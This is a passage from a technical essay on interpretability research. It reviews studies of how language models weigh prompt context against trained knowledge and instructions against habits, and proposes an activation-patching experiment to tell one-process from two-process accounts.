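Researchers who look for rival processes in real language models usually use prompts that contradict a fact the model learned in training. If a prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital, the model can copy "London" or recall "Warsaw". "Warsaw" is the trained association, as "hospital" was in the doctor prompt. Most of these prompts leave unclear which source the model should use, so answering "Warsaw" does not necessarily violate an instruction.

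### Memory heads and context heads

*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) tested two families of open models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on 62,992 prompts that each paired one of 248 countries with a false capital. The models recalled the true capital more often when the country was common in the training text, and larger models recalled it more often than smaller ones. These results would be expected if stronger memories were harder to displace, but a single calculation that weighed prior knowledge against the evidence in the prompt would give the same pattern.

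To find the heads responsible in Pythia-1.4b, the researchers calculated how much each of its 384 attention heads raised "Warsaw" relative to "London". They then multiplied the output of the most promising heads by various constants and kept one "memory head" and one "in-context head". Multiplying the memory head's output by −0.7 raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 26% to 86.2% and lowered the share that followed memory from 43% to 4%.

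A negative multiplier reverses the head's output, so whatever had supported "Warsaw" now counted against it. The result shows that someone can steer the model through this head, but it is weaker evidence of how much the head normally contributes to remembering. Strengthening the head raised remembered answers only to 50%. The words it promoted most strongly were largely geographical, and the same settings failed on CounterFact, a dataset that also covers companies, languages and people, where remembered answers and answers from the prompt both became rarer. The head may therefore be specific to places, and "memory head" is too general a name for it.

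Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, used a wider range of facts and prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small scored the false answer above the true one on 96% of 10,000 prompts. Two of its 144 heads accounted for about 70% of all the heads' contributions in favour of the true answer. Both heads attended mainly to "Google" and favoured "Apple" by lowering the score of "Google". Like allolactose in the lac operon, they promoted an outcome by disabling something that would have prevented it.

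In these heads, the researchers then multiplied the attention from the end of the prompt to the false answer by five. This changed 2 of GPT-2's 33,264 attention values and raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50%. In the larger Pythia-6.9B, changing three values raised the share from 30% to 50%. Removing the two heads from GPT-2 reduced the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%.

### Suppressing falsehoods or suppressing copying

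Every statement in these prompts was false, so the heads might suppress answers that contradict what the model remembers, or they might suppress copying in general.

Suppose copying adds 12 to the score of whichever company the prompt names, suppression subtracts 3 from it, and memory adds 5 to "Apple". If the prompt names Google, "Google" leads "Apple" by 12 − 3 − 5 = 4. Multiplying the suppression by five gives "Apple" a lead of 8, as both accounts predict. If the prompt names Apple, heads that oppose only falsehoods should do nothing. If the heads oppose copying, the same fivefold increase should reduce the score of "Apple" from 14 to 2, so an unrelated word may score higher.

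Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, ran this test by putting the true answer in the prompt. GPT-2 gave the true answer less than 90% of the time when the attention was multiplied by five, and less than 70% when it was multiplied by ten. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70% at ten, mostly answering "the" or "also" when it failed. Altering random heads in the same layers of GPT-2 had little effect on the original prompts at these strengths, so the selected heads do matter, but they suppress copying whether the copied word is true or false.

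Much of GPT-2's apparent recall may also have come from the prompt, because the subject's name contained the true answer in 62.3% of its prompts, as in "Honda Aviator". With a multiplier of ten, GPT-2 gave the true answer on 71% of these prompts but on only 23% of the rest, where 45% of its answers were neither the true answer nor the false one from the prompt. Pythia-6.9B did better without such hints, with true answers rising from about 30% to about 40%, so some of its answers probably do reflect recall.

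Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found another fault in the data. Ortu and colleagues had meant to include only facts that each model completed correctly without the false statement, but only 5,179 of the 10,000 GPT-2 prompts met that condition, compared with 9,137 for Pythia. After correcting this in their replication, Dotsinski and colleagues still found a few specialised heads in both models, and attention layers still mattered more than feedforward layers.

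The size of the effect depended heavily on the wording. The table gives the share of true answers from GPT-2 small, counting only cases in which its answer was one of the two candidates.

| Prompt | Unaltered heads | Attention multiplied by five |
|---|---|---|
| "Redefine", then the same sentence again | 5% | 46% |
| "Review", then the same sentence again | 2% | 31% |
| "Validate", then the same sentence again | 6% | 50% |
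| "Redefine", then a question | 50% | 94% |

Asking a question instead of repeating the sentence reduced copying about as much as altering the heads did. This suggests that much of the copying came from GPT-2's tendency to complete a repeated sentence the same way. The 94% is also less impressive than it looks, because the altered model gave neither answer on about 1,400 of the 4,329 questions.

The heads also worked better on some subjects than on others. More than half of the GPT-2 prompts were about cars or computers, whose names often include the maker's. After the change, the true answer won most often in just three subject categories: cars, computers, and internet and telecoms. Campregher and colleagues found two heads in Pythia-6.9B whose effect reversed depending on the subject. One of them favoured the prompt's answer for locations and the remembered answer for languages, but its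 average contribution was almost zero, so an analysis of the whole dataset would have missed it.

In Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, Dotsinski and colleagues found one head that strongly favoured the false answer. Disabling it, or strengthening the two heads that most favoured the true answer, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. Many heads may contribute to the choice of answer, or the method for finding heads may have missed the important ones.

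### Heads that contribute to both answers

In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) reject the assumption that each head serves either memory or context. They compared prompts containing a single false sentence with prompts containing a coherent paragraph supporting the same falsehood, mainly in Gemma. They removed heads one at a time and measured the change in the probability of each answer. The table shows the four heads whose removal most raised the probability of the prompt's answer when the falsehood was a single sentence.

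| Head (layer, number) | Prompt's answer, one sentence | Prompt's answer, paragraph | Remembered answer, paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| 15, 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 | +0.09 |
| 13, 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 | +0.07 |

Removing either of the last two heads helped the prompt's answer in the first situation and harmed it in the second. (Li and colleagues call all four "context heads", although a head whose removal helps the context would more naturally count as a memory head. The reversal is the same under either name.)

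*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) concludes from this that Yu and colleagues' division of heads does not generalise well, and calls the change between the two situations slight. But a persuasive paragraph differs considerably from one false sentence, and some heads may be useful only with the paragraph.

Li and colleagues ranked heads by how much removing each one helped the remembered answer, then removed several together. With the paragraph in the prompt, that answer had a probability of 0.03. Removing the top-ranked head raised it to 0.12 and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Heads in later layers receive different inputs once earlier heads are gone, so the effects of removing individual heads need not add up.

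These results count against giving memory and context separate heads. They do not rule out separate realisers, because two processes can share a head if they occupy different directions within it. Li and colleagues' own theoretical model illustrates this. It has two layers with one head each, and its second head both copies a word from the prompt and recalls a fact. It gives the remembered answer if

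e^C₁ × C₃ < e^C₂ × C₄,

and copies otherwise. C₁ sets how strongly the head attends to the word it might copy, and C₃ how strongly it outputs that word. C₂ and C₄ do the same for the subject of the fact and the remembered answer. If C₁ to C₄ are 2, 1, 1 and 2, the two sides are 7.4 and 5.4, so the model copies. Raising C₄ to 3 makes the right side 8.2, and the model recalls the fact instead.

Changing C₄ does not change the score that copying contributes, so this single head contains two components that can change independently. Changing C₂, however, can affect copying, because a head's attention weights must sum to 1 and more weight on the subject leaves less for the word being copied.

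The model also suggests why removing more heads can help less. The second head needs information from the first to copy. Removing only the first head therefore stops the second from copying but still lets it recall facts, while removing both eliminates recall as well.

We do not know whether Gemma's heads have this structure. The construction assumes that the vectors for different words are nearly perpendicular, and the proof that training can produce the second head simplifies the model further.

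Li and colleagues also developed a method that partly limits their own conclusion. Their method, JuICE, selects heads whose scaling helps on average in every kind of conflict tested. It runs the model once to record those heads' outputs, then runs it again and adds scaled copies of the recorded outputs. Averaged over six subjects, Gemma's accuracy on remembered facts changed as follows:

| Prompt | Unaltered Gemma | With JuICE |
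|---|---|---|
| No contradiction | 78.1% | 79.1% |
| One false sentence | 11.3% | 75.3% |
| A false paragraph | 0.2% | 73.4% |

The researchers chose the heads using only questions about capitals, but the method also worked on questions about sports, authors and companies. Some heads therefore have a fairly stable influence, even though others switch between favoring the remembered fact and favoring the prompt.

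### A direction that selects the source

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for the part of the model that decides between the sources. They added an instruction to each prompt, either to ignore the context or to listen only to it. They argue that a model that can follow both instructions must perform at least three steps, in some order:

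1. recall an answer from training;
2. read an answer from the prompt;
3. choose between them.

The researchers trained their main model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 examples of the task. They scored it by pair accuracy, the share of questions on which it followed both instructions correctly. To locate each step, they ran the model on two prompts that differed in only one respect and patched the outputs of attention layers at the last token.

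Patching layers 12 to 16 between prompts with opposite instructions reversed the model's choice of source. The remembered answer arrived at the last token mainly in layers 13 to 18, and the answer from the prompt mainly after layer 24. Neither answer could be patched successfully without layer 24. The researchers suggest that this layer passes on the answer from whichever source the model has already chosen.

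They then used a method based on distributed alignment search to find a single direction after layer 16 that encoded the choice between memory and context. They removed the instruction from the prompt and set the value along this direction by hand, to −6 for memory and 6 for context. Pair accuracy was 83%, compared with 95% when the model received the instruction in words.

The direction also worked in related models that had not received the special training. In the ordinary instruct model, it gave a pair accuracy of 73%, far higher than the written instruction did. This makes it less likely that the training created the selector from nothing. In the base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, pair accuracy was 0% without examples, but with ten examples in the prompt the direction worked better than the written instruction.

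Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-v0.3 7B each had their own one-dimensional subspace that worked similarly. In all three model families, versions that were better at the task also separated the two instructions more clearly along the direction, with a correlation of 0.908 for Llama and above 0.87 for the other two. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) continues this work with a steering direction meant to generalise across kinds of conflict, and evaluates steering on five benchmarks.

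Li and colleagues' results and Minder and colleagues' results are compatible. If the effect of later heads depends on an earlier selection between memory and context, the same head could support memory on one prompt and context on another, and would look inconsistent when studied alone. But nobody has shown that this explains the Gemma heads whose effect switched, and the two teams used different models and prompts.

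### Two rivals or one selector

A direction that controls whether a model gives the answer in the prompt or the one it remembers may be a switch, which lets only one answer through, or a bias, which adds support to one answer but can be outweighed by support for the other. Let R be the support for the answer read from the prompt, M the support for the remembered answer, and *k* the value along the direction. With a bias, the margin in favor of the prompt's answer is R − M + *k*, while with a switch the sign of *k* alone determines the answer. The table uses R = 6, with M = 9 for a well-known fact and M = 3 for an obscure one.

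| *k* | Biased contest, well-known fact | Biased contest, obscure fact | Switch, either fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | −9 (memory) | −3 (memory) | Memory |
| −1 | −4 (memory) | 2 (prompt) | Memory |
| 1 | −2 (memory) | 4 (prompt) | Prompt |
| 6 | 3 (prompt) | 9 (prompt) | Prompt |

The two accounts agree in the first and last rows and differ in between. Minder and colleagues report accuracy only for one strong setting in each direction, which is like testing only those two rows. To tell a switch from a bias, they would need to test intermediate settings on facts the model has learned to different degrees.

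The order of the layers gives some support to the switch. The choice appears to be in place by layer 16, but the answer from the prompt reaches the last token mainly after layer 24, so the model does not seem to choose by comparing two finished answers. The processes could still compete over the value of *k* before one of them is selected. How well the model has learned a fact might help to set *k* when the prompt contains no instruction, which would explain Yu and colleagues' finding about common countries.

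More recent evidence on the strength of memory is hard to interpret. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that when the prompt contained a single source, four of five models followed it about equally often however certain they were of the remembered fact. They followed it 97% to 100% of the time when the fact was uncertain and 94% to 99% when it was certain. A switch set to "prompt" would produce this pattern, but so would a contest in which the prompt's support was far stronger. Because the rates are so close to 100%, only the margins could show whether a stronger memory made any difference.

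The answer may also vary between models with the same design and training data. In *Shortcut Before Circuit*, Liao and Liang (2026) studied conflicts between two statements in the prompt, with no remembered fact involved. In their training documents, the correct answer was always both the most recent value and the rarest. All 75 small transformers in the main experiment reached at least 99.9% accuracy. They then edited the documents so that the most recent value was no longer the rarest. In the most variable case, three networks trained from different random starting points gave the response that a preference for rare values predicts on 10%, 48% and 98% of documents. A selector found in one copy of a model may therefore be missing from another copy that performs equally well.

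### Which conditions the experiments test

None of these studies set out to test the six conditions for conflict, and together they cover them unevenly:

1. Separate realisers: Yu and colleagues and Ortu and colleagues identify different heads for the two sides. The replications and Li and colleagues show that a head's role can depend on the prompt. Minder and colleagues find partly different layers for the two answers, but both need layer 24. No study fits an alignment map that gives the two answers separate coordinates.
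2. Independent change: Yu and colleagues count both answers after each change, but a rise in one share tends to lower the other, so the counts cannot show that a change was selective. The same problem affects Ortu and colleagues and both replications. Li and colleagues come closer, since JuICE hardly changes accuracy when there is no contradiction. Minder and colleagues replace each answer separately, but only under the instruction that selects it.
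3. An answer of its own: Dotsinski and colleagues check that the model gives the true answer when the prompt does not contradict it, as Ortu and colleagues had intended to do. Yu and colleagues make the same check for CounterFact, and Li and colleagues measure how often the model passes it. Minder and colleagues obtain both answers by changing the instruction. Campregher and colleagues show that the suppressing heads have no fixed answer, though they can still push against copying.
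4. Opposition: Yu and colleagues, Ortu and colleagues and both replications find heads that push in opposite directions on the same prompts, and changing those heads alters the answers. Li and colleagues find mixed effects of this kind with single false sentences. Minder and colleagues do not establish that the rejected answer is still active once the model has chosen.
5. Relative strength: Yu and colleagues, Ortu and colleagues and both replications strengthen or weaken one side at a time. Li and colleagues change several heads at once, but always to help the same answer. Minder and colleagues change the selector and leave the strength of each answer alone. Nobody strengthens recall and copying together to see which wins.
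6. Better prediction: no study compares its account with a one-process model on the same interventions.

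## Tests on language models: explicit instructions against trained associations

Prompts that merely state a false capital are ambiguous. An instruction to use only a glossary, or to avoid a particular word, removes most of that ambiguity, so a model that gives its habitual answer has failed to follow the instruction.

### Redefined words

The doctor prompt is one of 176 items in Wang's study, each in four wordings: a game rule, a glossary, a technical document and a definition limited to one passage. For every item, Wang averages the neutral margin over several words, such as "class" or "record", then subtracts the margin with the familiar word. The difference is the interference, which for the doctor prompt in Gemma-2-2B-Instruct is 16.64 − 8.03 = 8.61. Because the two candidate answers stay the same, the subtraction cancels any bias toward "hospital" over "forest" that a model has regardless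 of the prompt.

This is an extreme case. Average interference across all items was positive in each of the 11 open models Wang tested, ranging from 1.31 in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to 2.71 in Qwen2.5-7B. Margins are logarithms, so a familiar word typically reduced the odds in favour of the instructed answer by a factor of about 4 to 15.

Wang also measured each association's strength by leaving out the definition and recording how much higher the habitual answer then scored than the instructed one. The last column below gives the increase in interference per unit of that gap.

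| Kind of redefinition | Example | Mean interference | Increase per unit of association strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | "small" means "big" | 1.16 | 0.026 (not clearly above zero) |
| Arbitrary | "doctor" means "forest" | 3.97 | 0.202 |
| Other sense or entity | "jaguar" means "car" | 2.66 | 0.150 |
| Technical term | "thread" means "process" | 2.54 | 0.185 |

In the toy account, the increase would be 1, because a habit that gives "hospital" a lead of 9 without the glossary entry also reduces the margin by 9 when the entry is present. If the entry switched the habit off, the increase would be 0. The measured values suggest that a definition removes most, but not all, of a habit's influence. They may understate what remains, because the lead without a definition also depends on how common the two answers are in general, which doesn't affect interference. A single calculation that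 gave some weight to prior associations would produce the same relationship, so the relationship is not evidence of two processes.

Recent models can follow definitions well. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested three newer models, including GPT-6-astra. Adding a document's own definitions raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy on synthetic questions from 70% to 97%. With so few errors left, trained associations can only rarely have overridden the definitions, but a familiar word could still reduce the model's margin for the correct answer without changing any answers.

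### What patching restored

Wang tested which activations could restore the lost margin in five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. In a typical prompt, Wang redefined "small" to mean "big" and asked for a synonym of "small". The instructed answer is "big" and the habitual one is "tiny". Wang copied activations from the neutral version of the prompt at up to three positions: the defined word, its new meaning, and the word in the question. A recovery of 0 means the patch left the margin unchanged, and 1 means it restored the neutral margin.

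| Model | Layer | All three positions | Best two positions | All three, with the new meaning's activation from another item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3 | 0.99 | 0.89 | −4.26 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 15 | 0.92 | 0.59 | −0.62 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12 | 1.05 | 0.69 | −0.54 |
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 3 | 1.04 | 0.68 | −2.43 |
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 1.06 | 0.87 | −1.14 |

Patching a single position sometimes made the result much worse. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, patching only the defined word gave a recovery of −2.46, and patching only the word in the question gave −2.35, but patching both gave 0.89. Either patch alone probably breaks the match between the two words, so the definition no longer applies to the question.

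The last column of the table comes from a control in which Wang took the activation for the new meaning from a different item. In Gemma-2-2B, the ordinary three-position patch lowered the scores of habitual answers such as "tiny" by 3.72 on average and raised those of the instructed answers by 0.17. With the activation from another item, the habitual answers fell further, by 6.02, but the instructed answers fell by 8.04, so the margin shrank. Lowering the habitual answer is therefore not enough to restore the instructed one. The control is less informative about how the network links a word to its new meaning, because the other item usually had a different instructed answer, and an activation that carries "cold" would do little to raise the score of "big".

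The recoveries near 1 are also less impressive than they look, because the neutral and original prompts differ only in the defined word and the word in the question. Copying activations at those two positions before the first layer would be equivalent to entering the neutral prompt, so it would restore the whole margin in any network, including one with a single variable. In three of the five models, the chosen location was layer 2 or 3, which comes close to this. A patch at the position of the new meaning is more informative. That position holds the same word in both prompts, so the patch can transfer only what the network has added from the context.

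All the patched items were antonyms, the only kind of redefinition for which a stronger association did not predict more interference. The patching results therefore do not explain why stronger associations interfere more in the other three kinds, one of which includes the doctor prompt.

### Forbidden words

An instruction conflicts more directly with a trained association when it forbids the habitual answer itself. In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked Llama-2 chat models to complete facts, such as the state where the Golden Gate Bridge stands, while forbidding one word. Forbidding the correct answer (here, "California") reduced its odds on average more than a thousandfold compared with forbidding an irrelevant word such as "Florida".

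The researchers divided the 7-billion-parameter model into 1,057 components: the initial embedding, 1,024 attention heads and 32 feedforward networks. They took each component's output from a run where the instruction forbade the correct answer and put it into the final sum of a run where the instruction forbade a wrong one. Swapping the 35 most important components suppressed the correct answer as strongly as swapping all 1,057. In two larger versions of Llama-2, this took 36 and 34 components.

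The 35 components had little in common, which is a reason to doubt that they form a single prohibition process. The strongest head directed 57.1% of its attention to the forbidden word, while the one ranked twelfth directed only 0.04%. A head outside the 35 attended to the forbidden word and suppressed it more than the twelfth did. Some heads also responded to words that were not forbidden. When the prompt forbade "floor" but described the assistant as being "from California", the probability of "California" fell from 96.3% to 17.7%. At least part of the apparent obedience was therefore a cruder tendency to suppress words that the prompt mentions.

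Wang and colleagues suggest that they may have divided the model into the wrong units. They may be right, because a process can be a pattern spread over many heads. Their patches also changed only each component's direct contribution to the final sum, so later components could not respond to the change. The list of 35 components shows where suppression reaches the output, but not how many processes produced it.

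In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) tested when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct violates a prohibition. The model completed 2,500 prompts that had a one-word answer, such as "Spill the ___", with and without an instruction not to use the expected word. Under that instruction, it still used the word in 5% of sampled answers when the word's probability without the instruction was below 0.2, and in 44% when that probability was above 0.8.

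The model's single most likely answer broke the prohibition on 624 prompts. Rana compared the forbidden word's probability with and without the instruction:

| Effect of the prohibition on the word's probability | Share of the 624 failures | Share of the 1,876 successes |
|---|---|---|
| Raised it | 27.2% | 12.8% |
| Lowered it by more than 0.1 | 39.9% | 54.1% |
| Lowered it by 0.1 or less | 32.9% | 33.1% |

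Only the failures in the middle row are clearly cases where an instruction worked against a habit but was too weak to overcome it. In the top row, the instruction made the forbidden word more likely, so the habit did not overcome it in any ordinary sense. The bottom row is ambiguous because Rana's measure uses differences in probability. A prohibition that lowers a word's probability from 0.9999 to 0.99 halves its log-odds, but the drop on Rana's measure is only about 0.01. Some prohibitions that appear to have done nothing may therefore have had a large effect against a very strong habit.

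Rana also checked whether the model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not". It did so in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so this pattern does not explain the failures. An earlier version of the paper lacked this comparison. Rana corrected that and several other errors, then reran all the experiments.

On prompts where the forbidden word was most probable, the final feedforward network added 12.4 to the word's score when the model broke the prohibition and 9.7 when it obeyed, while the final attention layer subtracted 0.8 and 1.2. Without the prohibition, the contributions were nearly identical for the two groups of prompts. This comparison is better evidence than a list of positive and negative terms from a single run because it connects the terms to the instruction. However, each layer could still contain parts of one process or several.

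For the causal test, Rana replaced the residual stream at the last position with its value from the run without the prohibition. When the model had obeyed the prohibition, making this replacement after the second-to-last layer raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.24, and making it after the last layer raised it by 0.38. When the model had disobeyed, patching the later layers lowered the probability by up to 0.15. Rana concludes that these layers carry the instruction's effect in opposite directions in the two cases.

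After the last layer, however, the network has only the output left to compute. A patch there copies the complete answer from the other run, much as copying S did in the one-variable doctor network, so it repeats what the unpatched probabilities showed. The result for failures also depends on the choice of prompts. Rana patched equal numbers of prompts from each of five levels of baseline probability, which gave extra weight to failures where the word had been unlikely and the prohibition made it more likely. In 438 of the 624 failures, the word had a baseline probability of at least 0.8, and in those the prohibition lowered it by 0.19 on average. The same patch on the last layer should therefore raise the word's probability in most failures.

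### Competing instructions, and what probes can show

A developer's instructions usually go in a system message, which is supposed to take priority over the user's message. Geng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Control Illusion*, put contradictory requirements in the two messages, such as a reply only in French and a reply only in English. The six models they tested, which included GPT-4o, followed a single requirement 75% to 91% of the time. When the requirements conflicted, the models followed only the one in the system message in 10% to 46% of cases on average. The models also strongly favored some requirements over their opposites, whichever message contained them. A trained preference for a kind of output, as well as a rival instruction, can therefore cause an instruction to fail.

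Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, trained linear probes on one of these models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probes used activations at the end of the prompt to predict whether the reply would satisfy the requirement with priority, the other requirement, or neither. They scored above 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5, and their accuracy levelled off at around layer 10.

Zeng then compared the probes' directions across kinds of conflict. In some prompts, one requirement came from the system and the other from the user. In others, both were in the user's message, but one had the backing of a chief executive, a scientific journal or a majority of professionals. The probes for conflicts between system and user pointed in quite different directions from the other probes, and Zeng describes these as distinct subspaces. The subspaces correspond to kinds of conflict rather than to the system's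 instruction and the user's instruction.

To test whether the representations had any influence, Zeng subtracted the average activation for system–user conflicts from the average for conflicts settled by a majority, then added a multiple of the difference at layer 12. Zeng hoped this would make the model as obedient to the system as it was to the majority. In one example, the system required at least ten uses of "like" and the user allowed fewer than two. Strong steering produced 20 uses, which met the system's requirement. When Zeng swapped the two requirements, the same steering produced 339 uses, which met the user's requirement instead. The vector pushed the model towards repeating "like" regardless of who had asked for it. The examples are few and hand-picked, and random vectors of the same length sometimes shortened replies too, so even Zeng's more general conclusion that the vector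 strengthens instruction following is tentative.

Zeng also calculated how much the words of each requirement contributed, through attention, to the first word of the reply. The contributions had opposite signs in 26% of system–user conflicts. This shows a kind of opposition, but Zeng's method for deciding which requirement prevailed is unreliable. It divides each contribution by the sum of the two, which reverses both signs when the sum is negative. For example, contributions of +1 and −3 become shares of −0.5 and 1.5, so the requirement that opposed the first word appears to have supported it.

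A successful probe shows that activations contain information that predicts a label. It doesn't show that later layers use this information, or that one part of the network produces it by a rule of its own. In the four-neuron layer from the discussion of maps, where a different neuron is active on each prompt, a linear probe could learn any yes-or-no label for the four prompts. It could even learn whether a prompt has an odd number of letters, though no process in the layer counts letters. Zeng's probes have an easier task still, because they predict behaviour that the model is about to produce. They may also rely on the type of requirement. If the model nearly always gives a short reply when requirements conflict over length, a probe can predict the outcome by detecting that the conflict is about length, without detecting any decision.

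Robot controllers can encode an instruction without following it. In *Beyond Linear Decodability*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied controllers that reached for the object they had usually picked up in training, even though the researchers could read the instructed object from the controllers' activations. They hypothesised that the instruction signal was outweighed by a stronger signal from habit. They isolated the instruction signal by comparing activations for the same scene under two instructions. Amplifying this signal in one controller raised success on a set of picking tasks from 3.8% to 53.0%. Moving the signal associated with habit from the usual object to the instructed one raised success to 50.8%.

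This comes closer to testing for two processes than a probe can, because the researchers changed the instruction signal and the habit signal separately. But the habit signal was mixed with the visual difference between the objects, so the second intervention may partly have made one object look like the other to the controller. The first intervention added 32 times the original instruction signal, which probably produced activations far outside the normal range. The retraining results are more reassuring. At one layer, retraining lengthened the average instruction signal from 3.4 to 14.1, while the habit signal fell only from 26.1 to 22.9. Both kept roughly their original directions, so an engineer could apparently strengthen the instruction signal without greatly changing the habit signal.

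### An experiment that could separate the two accounts

The table lists the conditions for conflict that each study tests, at least in part.

| Study | Conditions tested | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Wang | An answer of its own, relative strength | The patches replace information about the definition and the habit together |
| Wang and colleagues | An answer of its own (recall only), opposition | The study does not look for the parts that recall the fact |
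| Rana | An answer of its own (habit only), opposition, relative strength | Only the habit's strength varies |
| Geng and colleagues | An answer of its own | The study measures only behaviour |
| Zeng | Opposition | Steering does not target either instruction |
| Ji and colleagues | Independent change, opposition, relative strength | Habit is mixed with appearance |

None of these studies uses an alignment map to give instruction and habit separate coordinates, and none compares a two-process model with a one-process model on the same interventions. Minder and colleagues' direction for controlling whether a model relies on memory or context changes which candidate answer the model chooses but not the candidates themselves, so it does not fill this gap.

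The doctor prompt would be a good test case. The two-variable model is the toy account with G and H, and the one-variable alternative has only S, the finished margin. A single high-end GPU is enough to patch a model the size of Gemma-2-2B-Instruct.

The experimenter should keep "forest" and "hospital" as the answers throughout and vary G and H in several steps. To vary G, they could word the glossary entry more or less strongly. To vary H, they could query words with stronger or weaker links to "hospital", perhaps from "class" through "building" to "doctor". Any glossary entry in the prompt must define the queried word, or the definition will not apply.

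Adding a sentence that uses "doctor" in its ordinary sense may weaken the definition instead of strengthening the habit, and the experimenter could not tell which. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) give evidence of this risk in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*. They told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as another, across 870 ordered pairs of words. After an instruction to read "letter" as "mouse", for example, the model would tend to complete "The cat chased the tiny gray" with "letter". Adding a single ordinary sentence about a mouse could make "mouse" the preferred answer again, though such a sentence had almost no effect without the instruction.

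The values of G and H come from unpatched margins. The margin for a neutral word with an entry gives G, and the further drop in the margin for a familiar word gives H. If the drop depends on the wording of the entry, the experimenter should add an interaction to the two-variable model before patching. The experimenter can then use distributed alignment search to look for coordinates for G and H at the last token, one layer at a time. For a fair comparison, S should get as many dimensions as G and H together.

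The most informative swaps are between prompts with the same margin. Suppose the doctor prompt has G = 17 and H = 9, a prompt with a weaker entry and association has G = 12 and H = 4, and one with a stronger entry and association has G = 20 and H = 12. The margin is 8 in all three. If the network has already combined G and H into one number, that number is the same in each run, and copying it from one run to another will change nothing.

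| Copied into the doctor prompt | Margin if there are two variables | Margin if there is one |
|---|---|---|
| H from the weaker prompt | 13 | 8 |
| G from the weaker prompt | 3 | 8 |
| G and H from the weaker prompt | 8 | 8 |
| G from the stronger prompt, H from the weaker prompt | 16 | 8 |

"Forest" wins in every row, so the experimenter has to compare margins. Other sets of prompts should have margins just below zero, where replacing H with a weaker value should make "forest" win. That change is the result that matters for a claim about overrides.

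The joint swap in the last row is essential because single swaps may not predict its effect. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) reports that representations of instructions in language models are linearly separable but interact non-additively.

The experimenter should use only some of the queried words and wordings for the search and compute the scores on the rest. Otherwise the coordinates for H might encode which word the prompt contains instead of how strongly that word supports "hospital". As controls, the experimenter should repeat the search once in an untrained copy of the network and once with the values of H shuffled among the words.

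Two processes would be the better account if margins on new words were close to 13, 3 and 16, the two-variable model had the smaller error over several layers, and the controls failed. One process would be the better account if swapping the coordinates for S between new prompts transferred the whole margin, starting at the first layer where patching the last token has any effect, and if swaps between prompts with equal margins had no effect. Failing to find G and H would not be enough to show that one process is the better account.

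Other results would require a different model. If replacing H matters only on prompts without an entry, the network has a switch. If the single swaps succeed but the joint swap leaves the margin near 8, the map probably omits a route to the answer.

Swaps do not alter the network's rules, so a separate test is needed to show whether one rule can change independently. The experimenter could train a small edit to the weights that halves the habit's contribution, H, for some words, then measure H and G for other words. If H also halves for those words and G barely changes, engineers can change the habit's rule by itself. To test relative strength, the experimenter would scale both variables at once. Doubling both should give a margin of 34 − 18 = 16, and halving G while doubling H should give "hospital" the higher score.
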